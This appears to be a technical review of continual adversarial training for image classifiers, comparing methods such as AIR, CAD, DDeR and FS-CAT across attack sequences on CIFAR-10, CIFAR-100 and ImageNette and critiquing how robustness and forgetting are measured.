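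Zhou and Hua trained a model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, first against PGD and then against FGSM, without AIR. It ended with 96.96% accuracy under FGSM and 2.56% under PGD. Both attacks are allowed exactly the same alterations, so the model's true robust accuracy is at most 2.56%, even though the scores look like those of a model that learned a second task and forgot the first. The high FGSM score is probably due to gradient masking, in which successful alterations exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them.

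With AIR, the scores were 97.93% under FGSM and 96.25% under PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD after the same sequence was 43.00% with AIR and 17.14% without it. AIR therefore prevented a serious failure, but this isn't evidence that a model can keep two different kinds of defence.

Zhou and Hua also include unaltered images as a training stage. After plain training on PGD, then FGSM, then unaltered images, accuracy under PGD was 21.87%, compared with 42.35% for AIR. Some of the plain model's lost accuracy comes from stopping adversarial training in the last stage, which a defender could avoid.

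In their experiment with two PGD budgets, plain training on the weak attack and then the strong one gave 36.59% accuracy under the weak attack and 39.35% under the strong one. This is odd because the larger budget allows every alteration that the smaller one does, so the strong attack must have missed some alterations that work.

CAD's results also suggest that different ℓ∞ searches have a lot in common. After training on PGD alone, CAD classified 71% to 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under four ℓ∞ searches it had not seen. Four updates on other ℓ∞ searches raised this to 76% to 78%. By contrast, Dai and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained model scored only 6% under StAdv. Part of that gap reflects the attackers' different levels of access, but StAdv's pixel shifts also differ much more from the training attack than the unseen ℓ∞ searches do.

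CAD's second sequence is more varied. It starts with three ℓ∞ attacks, followed by attacks that keep the ℓ2 or ℓ1 change small, and ends with attacks that alter only a few pixels. CAD's average accuracy over all the attacks so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2%. All nine attacks change colour values directly, so even this sequence doesn't test whether a model defended against noise remains robust to it after training on pixel shifts.

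Wang and colleagues tested DDeR on a sequence of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise. Its final accuracies were 58.33%, 42.75% and 38.21%, and they report a union accuracy of 38.21%. The union can equal the ℓ1 accuracy only if every image classified correctly under the ℓ1 attack was also classified correctly under the other two. The reported union equals the ℓ1 accuracy for all seven methods in the table, so it is probably the lowest of the three accuracies. The true union could be anywhere between 0% and 38.21%.

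The budgets in that experiment are puzzling too. The paper lists an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the usual value for CIFAR-10, for images of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly, that budget changes each colour value by about a third of a brightness step, while the ℓ∞ attack can change each by up to eight steps. Yet accuracy was 16 points lower under ℓ2 noise than under ℓ∞ noise. Either the actual ℓ2 budget was larger than the one listed or the ℓ∞ attack was weak.

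DDeR was also tested on fog, snow, Gabor, elastic and JPEG alterations, and scored between 47.49% and 60.45%. These threat models are much more varied, but they were used only after training had finished. The scores therefore measure robustness to unforeseen attacks and can't show whether DDeR would forget a defence against snow after learning one against elastic deformation.

### What the scores reveal about forgetting

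None of the five methods' main scores gives the accuracy under an attack both just after the model learned it and later, so these scores don't measure forgetting. For example, CAD's average accuracy fell from 94.5% after the first attack to 89.1% after the second. CAD could have forgotten nothing and scored 94.5% under the first attack and 83.7% under the second, or it could have lost 10 points under the first attack and scored 93.7% under the second.

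On ImageNet-100, CAD scored 83.7% under the first attack and 81.9% under the ninth, each measured at its own stage. These figures show that the model kept learning, but not how much of each defence it retained. A separate plot gives better evidence of retention because it tracks error rates over the whole sequence. Without CAD's protections, the error rates on PGD and an ℓ2 attack called CW exceeded 50% by the last stage.

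The SSEAT researchers chose final accuracy because they consider it more practical than accuracy after each update. It is the right figure for deciding whether to deploy the finished model, but it can't distinguish a model that lost a defence from one that never learned it well. The stage-by-stage plots for DDeR and FS-CAT come closer to measuring forgetting, although tables would be more useful because readers could calculate backward transfer from them.

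FS-CAT's results barely changed with the order of the five attacks:

| Order of training | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack, DeepFool | 42.71% | 33.53% | 36.02% | 28.91% | 32.11% |
| CW, DeepFool, FGSM, AutoAttack, PGD | 41.08% | 34.82% | 36.45% | 30.54% | 32.72% |

Reordering FS-CAT's five attacks changes no score by more than 1.7 points. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, reordering four attacks changed union accuracy by almost 8 points under Croce and Hein's sampling. One likely reason for the difference is that FS-CAT's attacks are more alike, so its results don't show that order is unimportant for more varied attacks.

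The length of the sequence seems to matter more. After ten attacks, FS-CAT's accuracy under FGSM was 27.64%, well below its score after five. Without a jointly trained model for comparison, it isn't clear how much of this loss is due to forgetting.

### Learning new classes under one attack

"Robust continual learning" can also mean learning new classes while resisting a single kind of attack. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. Their network learned the tasks in turn, with a memory of 200 earlier images. All the attacks used noise with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255.

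Adversarial training made the network forget old classes faster. On unaltered images, forgetting rose from 60.0 to 80.6 points and final accuracy fell from 48.8% to 28.2%. The increase in forgetting is far larger than the standard deviations over three seeds, which were 2.3 and 1.1 points. Adversarial training did add some robustness, raising final accuracy under PGD from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Mi and colleagues trace the extra forgetting to the training loss. For a wrong class, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that class's logit is simply the probability the model gives it:

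∂L/∂h_old = p_old

The higher the probability the network gives an incorrect class, the harder training pushes down that class's logit. Suppose a network already trained on cats is now being trained on trucks. It might give "cat" a probability of 5% on an unaltered truck image and 40% on an attacked one, so the attacked image pushes the "cat" logit down eight times as hard. Training uses many attacked images of new classes and few images of old classes to counteract them, so the network gradually stops predicting the old classes.

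When the researchers told the network which pair of classes to choose between, adversarial training raised forgetting only from 5.0 to 10.2 points. This fits their explanation, because old and new classes no longer compete. The explanation doesn't apply directly to sequences of attacks, where the model is usually trained on all the classes at every stage. CAD is a partial exception because it adds a new set of outputs for each attack. "Cat under PGD" and "cat under DeepFool" have separate outputs, which CAD merges for the final answer.

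Their results include another case of low forgetting caused by weak learning. Forgetting on attacked images was 69.6 points with adversarial training but only 12.6 points without it, because the network then had little robustness to lose. Neither figure can be compared with the forgetting in Dai and colleagues' sequences, because here the network is forgetting classes rather than defences against earlier attacks.

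### Which comparisons are valid?

The safest comparisons are between versions of one method in the same experiment. SSEAT, for example, scored 78.35% under PGD and 81.92% on unaltered images. Without its replay and consistency rules, it scored 72.49% and 60.52%. These additions probably helped, especially on unaltered images, but the results don't show how either version would do against fresh attacks.

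Comparisons between AIR and joint training are also useful, because both used the same kinds of attack and the same network design. On CIFAR-10, AIR trained on PGD and then FGSM scored 43.00% against PGD and 52.26% against FGSM, while joint training on both scored 42.56% and 49.81%. Elsewhere in the table, joint training on unaltered images and FGSM should give the same result in either order, but its accuracy under FGSM is listed as 47.65% in one column and 57.65% in another. AIR scored 51.48% when FGSM came second, so whether it beat joint training depends on which figure is right.

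Some comparisons between methods in the same paper are uneven. On ImageNet-100, the methods compared with CAD include adversarially trained models, but the attackers' knowledge of the target model differed between methods. DDeR builds on CLIP, a network already trained on images and text, which it keeps frozen. It trains about 58,000 parameters, while the methods compared with it train more than 80 million. All these methods use the same network design, but it is unclear from the paper whether the others also start from CLIP, so CLIP's earlier training may explain some of DDeR's lead.

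The FS-CAT paper reports a fairer test of this kind, in which rival methods received the same preliminary training. FS-CAT still beat SSEAT by 3.75 points under FGSM and 11.4 points on unaltered images.

Scores from different papers are a poor guide to which defence is best. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, CAD scored 94.5%, SSEAT 78.35% and AIR 43.00%. CAD's researchers say the attacker has full access in AIR's setting, and they cite AIR's low accuracy to question whether that setting is reasonable. But a stricter test is expected to produce lower scores. It is closer to compare AIR's 43.00% with the 51.7% CAD scored under full access, though this is still rough because the two methods use different networks and training procedures.

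The DDeR paper and the FS-CAT supplement both report ImageNet results for four PGD settings, but this pair of tables needs correcting before anyone relies on it. FS-CAT's figures are the same as DDeR's in reverse order, and most of the rival methods' figures are reversed in the same way. Two different methods trained on different amounts of data are very unlikely to produce identical scores. The reversal also makes FS-CAT appear to score 55.78% under 50-step PGD at a budget of 16/255 but only 27.66% at 8/255. DDeR's table shows the expected drop at the larger budget, from 51.03% to 24.12%.

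To compare the methods directly, researchers could save each method's model after every stage and run the same attacks from scratch on every saved model, with full access to it. The sequence should include at least one attack that moves pixels, such as StAdv, as well as attacks that add noise. Researchers should also attack the complete system, including the networks that CAD and DDeR use to decide how to handle each image.

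## Do CIFAR-10 and ImageNette give the same answer?

Dai and colleagues ran their two four-attack sequences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but divides them into 100 narrower classes of 600 images each. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) calls it sparser and more challenging for this reason.

Whether updating a model works as well as retraining it seems to depend on the dataset, but much of the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNette comes from the choice of first attack and how the comparison is set up.

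### Final results against joint training

The continual models in this table use Croce and Hein's sampling, with ALR at every stage. The joint models use MAX, which trains on the most damaging attack for each image. The figures are from the February 2025 preprint and cover all four attacks.

| Dataset | First attack | Continual: average | Continual: union | Joint: average | Joint: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
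| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 58.85% | 34.92% | 54.18% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 57.10% | 38.24% | 54.18% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 66.16% | 42.62% | 70.92% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 68.33% | 51.95% | 70.92% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 27.21% | 8.11% | 29.78% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 30.12% | 15.96% | 30.68% | 19.15% |

In the sequence that starts with ℓ2 noise, the continual model has higher average accuracy than the jointly trained model on CIFAR-10 but lower union accuracy. On ImageNette, its average accuracy is 4.8 points lower and its union accuracy is 12.7 points lower. Dai and colleagues conclude that the advantage over joint training seems specific to CIFAR-10.

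Accuracy under each attack shows where the difference comes from:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: continual | CIFAR-10: joint | ImageNette: continual | ImageNette: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 68.14% | 57.62% | 81.30% | 81.22% |
| StAdv | 58.50% | 52.30% | 69.35% | 70.70% |
| ℓ∞ | 36.39% | 41.69% | 43.13% | 56.94% |
| ReColor | 72.35% | 65.10% | 70.85% | 74.80% |

On both datasets, the continual model's main weakness is ℓ∞ noise, which entered training in the third stage. ℓ∞ noise is also the hardest of the four attacks for every model in this table, so it limits union accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the continual model is 6 to 11 points better under the other three attacks, which raises its average but doesn't make up for the effect of ℓ∞ noise on its union accuracy. On ImageNette it has no such lead, and its deficit under ℓ∞ noise is 13.8 points, compared with 5.3 on CIFAR-10.

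When ℓ∞ noise comes first, that deficit shrinks to 3 points on ImageNette and disappears on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model then beats joint training on both measures, although its 0.8-point lead in union accuracy could easily be chance. The CIFAR-100 tables appear to include two runs of each joint method on the same four attacks, which gives a rough idea of how much such figures vary. The two MAX runs differ by 0.4 points in union accuracy and 0.9 in average accuracy, and the two Random runs differ by 1 point in union accuracy.

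ALR doesn't generally help on CIFAR-100. In the sequence that starts with ℓ2 noise, it lowers final union accuracy from 10.57% to 8.11%, mainly because accuracy under StAdv falls from 19.78% to 10.89%. ALR makes almost no difference when ℓ∞ noise comes first.

### How much the first attack matters

Before any fine-tuning, the ℓ2-trained ImageNette model has a union accuracy of 3.16% over the four attacks, and the ℓ∞-trained one has 50.32%. The next table gives union accuracies through all three updates for models trained without ALR, alongside those for Random joint training, which uses one attack per batch, as Croce and Hein's sampling does.

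| Dataset | First attack | Before fine-tuning | After three updates | Joint training, Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1.24% | 29.44% | 30.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 11.90% | 37.23% | 30.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 2.34% | 10.57% | 14.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 7.45% | 15.83% | 13.60% |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 3.16% | 36.31% | 45.71% |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 50.32% | 50.55% | 45.71% |

On all three datasets, continual training beats Random joint training when it starts with ℓ∞ noise and does worse when it starts with ℓ2 noise. This comparison is fairer than the first one, which changed the training rule and added ALR to only one side.

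Continual and joint training can also be compared when both train on the worst attack per image (MAX). Starting from ℓ∞ noise, continual training with MAX and no ALR reaches a union accuracy of 41.48% on CIFAR-10, 54.19% on ImageNette and 18.61% on CIFAR-100. Joint MAX training reaches 37.44%, 55.31% and 19.15%. Continual training is therefore 4 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and about 1 point or less behind on the other two. So the claim that only CIFAR-10 favours continual training looks too strong, at least for a defender who starts with ℓ∞ noise.

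The updates help much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNette. Three updates raise the ℓ∞-trained model's union accuracy by 25 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2 points on ImageNette. With ALR, union accuracy on ImageNette falls slightly, from 52.92% to 51.95%. Replay also makes little difference on ImageNette, since training only on the newest attack each time ends at 50.29%, compared with 15.78% on CIFAR-10. An evaluator who tested only this ImageNette sequence could conclude that forgetting isn't much of a problem.

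The 50.32% starting point may be partly luck. The paper's other unregularised ℓ∞-trained ImageNette model scored only 43.49% under StAdv, so its union accuracy over the four attacks can't be higher than that. Starting at 43% would still be far above the ℓ2-trained model's 3%, but it would leave much more room for the updates to improve union accuracy.

### What differs between the experiments

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNette experiments differ in almost everything except the number of classes:

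| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | full-sized photographs, usually cropped to 224 × 224 |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 10, chosen to be easy to tell apart |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | about 950 |
| Network | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-18 |
| ℓ2 budget | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Images processed in 10 epochs | 500,000 | 500,000 | about 95,000 |

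The budgets probably explain much of the effect of the first attack. Training against ImageNette's weak ℓ2 budget does little to prepare a model for other attacks. At 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ attacker who changes every colour value by the full 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of 12.2. That is about twelve times the ℓ2 budget, compared with three and a half times on CIFAR-10, so going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ noise is a much bigger step on ImageNette. Dai and colleagues keep the ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColor budgets the same on all three datasets, but attacks with the same budget may not be equally hard to resist on larger images.

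The ℓ∞-trained model in these sequences scores 61% under StAdv on ImageNette but only 15% on CIFAR-10, possibly because CIFAR-10's classes are more alike. They include cats and dogs, deer and horses, and automobiles and trucks, and an attacker may need only a small change to make the model mistake one for the other. ImageNette has classes as different as churches and golf balls.

The size of the training set affects fine-tuning. Ten epochs on ImageNette involve less than a fifth as many images as ten epochs on CIFAR-10, so the model gets far fewer updates if the batch size is the same. Matching CIFAR-10's 500,000 images would take about 53 epochs on ImageNette. In the sequence that starts with ℓ2 noise, going from 10 to 25 epochs per stage without ALR raises final union accuracy by 4.4 points on ImageNette and 1.8 on CIFAR-10, which gives some support to the idea that the number of updates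 matters.

The smaller network is a less convincing explanation for the large deficit in the ℓ2-first sequence. ResNet-18 has roughly a third as many parameters as WideResNet-28-10, and Dai and colleagues suggest that resisting more attacks may require a larger network. But ResNet-18 is large enough for the joint model to reach 55.31% union accuracy on ImageNette. A larger network might still learn new attacks more easily during a short round of fine-tuning.

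Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 is cleaner because the image size, network, budgets and total number of training images are the same. ALR raises final union accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2-first sequence and lowers it by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. The effect of ALR can therefore reverse without larger images or a different network. Having more classes, with fewer images in each, may be enough.

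Dai and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the difficulty of the dataset, where clean accuracy is only 60% to 70% and robust accuracy is much lower. The strength of the penalty may also contribute. Adding ALR to initial training lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 and 5.6 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.7 and 2.8 on CIFAR-10. A weaker penalty might work better on CIFAR-100, but the paper tests different strengths only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette.

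Researchers could separate the other causes with controlled experiments. Training on a random fifth of CIFAR-10 would show the effect of having fewer images. Shrinking ImageNette's photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and using CIFAR-10's network and ℓ2 budget would remove three differences at once. Researchers could test the effect of class similarity with Imagewoof, Jeremy Howard's companion to ImageNette, whose ten ImageNet classes are all dog breeds.

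### Limits of the two datasets

On CIFAR-10, an attack within the usual limits can produce an image that people also misclassify. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence.

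By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, most people made the same mistake as the model. The others showed no clear object. Leaving out all 727 would raise the model's accuracy to 79.49%. If people could correctly label every attacked image that the model got right, their average accuracy over the full test set would be about 90%. This is close to the limit the researchers had separately predicted for ever larger models and datasets.

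The 7.3% is a rough estimate because the three people were members of the research team and the study covered only ℓ∞ noise. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes more informal evidence that points the same way. A lecture audience saw two images attacked at 8/255 and, given a short list of classes, chose the attacker's target, though two images are too few to show how common this is.

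Some CIFAR-10 images seem to be unclear or mislabelled before any attack. Participants in Bartoldson and colleagues' study also labelled the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, and the published averages imply that they got 11% to 15% of them wrong. A strong model had misclassified the attacked versions of these images, so the human error rate for the whole dataset should be lower.

These problems matter little for models with union accuracies of 35% to 41%, because those scores are far below any ceiling near 90%. They could matter more in close comparisons, because invalid images may count more heavily against the stronger model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that images made to attack robust networks fool people more easily.

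ImageNette has the opposite limitation, because its classes are so distinct that people can recognise heavily altered images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled ImageNette photographs covered with geometric patterns. They had no time limit, saw 25 images at each difficulty level and averaged above 93% accuracy at every level. This result supports using strong, visible attacks on ImageNette, but it is weaker evidence about full ImageNet. Someone choosing between a church, a golf ball and a French horn can rely on a rough outline. A model trained on ImageNette only has to tell an English springer from nine things that aren't dogs, whereas a model trained on full ImageNet also has to tell it from other spaniels.

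### Choosing the headline figure

The first table shows that the best method on CIFAR-10 can depend on whether we compare average or union accuracy. In the ℓ2-first sequence, the continual model has higher clean accuracy than joint MAX training on all three datasets, by 2 to 5 points. On ImageNette, for example, it scores 85.30%, compared with 83.26% for joint MAX training.

At earlier stages, the evaluator also has to decide which attacks to include. After the second stage of the ℓ2-first ImageNette sequence, the defender knows about ℓ2 noise and StAdv but hasn't yet seen ℓ∞ noise or ReColor:

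| Model | Union over the two known attacks | Union over all four |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, MAX | 75.57% | 4.76% |
| Continual, with ALR | 69.89% | 18.09% |

The joint model does better than the continual model against the attacks it was built for, but worse against the next two. ALR barely changes the initial CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under ℓ2 noise, the only known attack, but raises its union accuracy over all four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27%. Known-attack accuracy and union accuracy are both useful because they correspond to the two error limits in the definition of continual adaptive robustness. Union accuracy depends on which future attacks the researchers chose, and a real defender couldn't calculate it in advance.

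Training time is even more sensitive to the method of reporting. Dai and colleagues count all ten epochs of fine-tuning but count joint training only up to its best epoch. If a 100-epoch joint training run takes 80 hours and its best epoch is the 60th, they report 48 hours. But a defender can't know that the 60th epoch is best without training further, so this method understates how long joint training takes. It may also explain why the reported time for MAX on CIFAR-10 is 79 hours with three attacks but only 56 with four.

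The listed times also vary between tables for models with identical accuracies. On CIFAR-10, regularised continual training takes 26.9 hours in one table, but the times in another add up to 20.8 hours. On ImageNette, the same Random model takes 9.6 hours in one table and 4.6 in another. These differences are large enough that the times are useful only for rough comparisons.

Whether continual training is faster depends on whether the defender knows all four attacks at the start. A defender who does can train the Random model for CIFAR-10 in about 13 hours, less than the whole continual sequence takes. When attacks arrive one at a time, retraining from scratch at each stage takes about 44 hours by Dai and colleagues' estimate, compared with 17 for continual training without ALR.

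The time for the latest update matters most to a defender whose deployed model is currently vulnerable. On ImageNette, the final update with ALR takes about half an hour. Joint MAX training takes 14.6 hours but reaches union accuracy 12.7 points higher. The defender could reasonably deploy the quick update first and replace it when the joint model is ready.

### Larger models and full ImageNet

The models in these sequences score well below the strongest ones. Dai and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model scores 51.44% under ℓ∞ noise, while Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with a much larger network and hundreds of millions of generated training images. Training on more data also let one of Bartoldson and colleagues' models beat the previous best by about 1 point with less than a third as many parameters. They tested only ℓ∞ robustness, so their work doesn't show whether a stronger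 ℓ∞ defence would also be a better starting point for learning StAdv or ReColor.

Evidence from full ImageNet is harder to obtain because generating attacked images takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, gives this as its reason for using only ten training images and five test images from each ImageNet class. That keeps every class but leaves far fewer images to learn from.

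Wang and colleagues report that FS-CAT, the continual defence designed for cases with few attacked images, consistently outperformed rival methods on CIFAR-100 and the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, in both clean and robust accuracy. This suggests that a ranking of update methods can carry over between datasets. But most attacks in the main FS-CAT test sequences are different ways of searching for small noise, so the results don't show whether starting with ℓ∞ noise would also help a full-ImageNet model learn to resist pixel shifts and colour changes.
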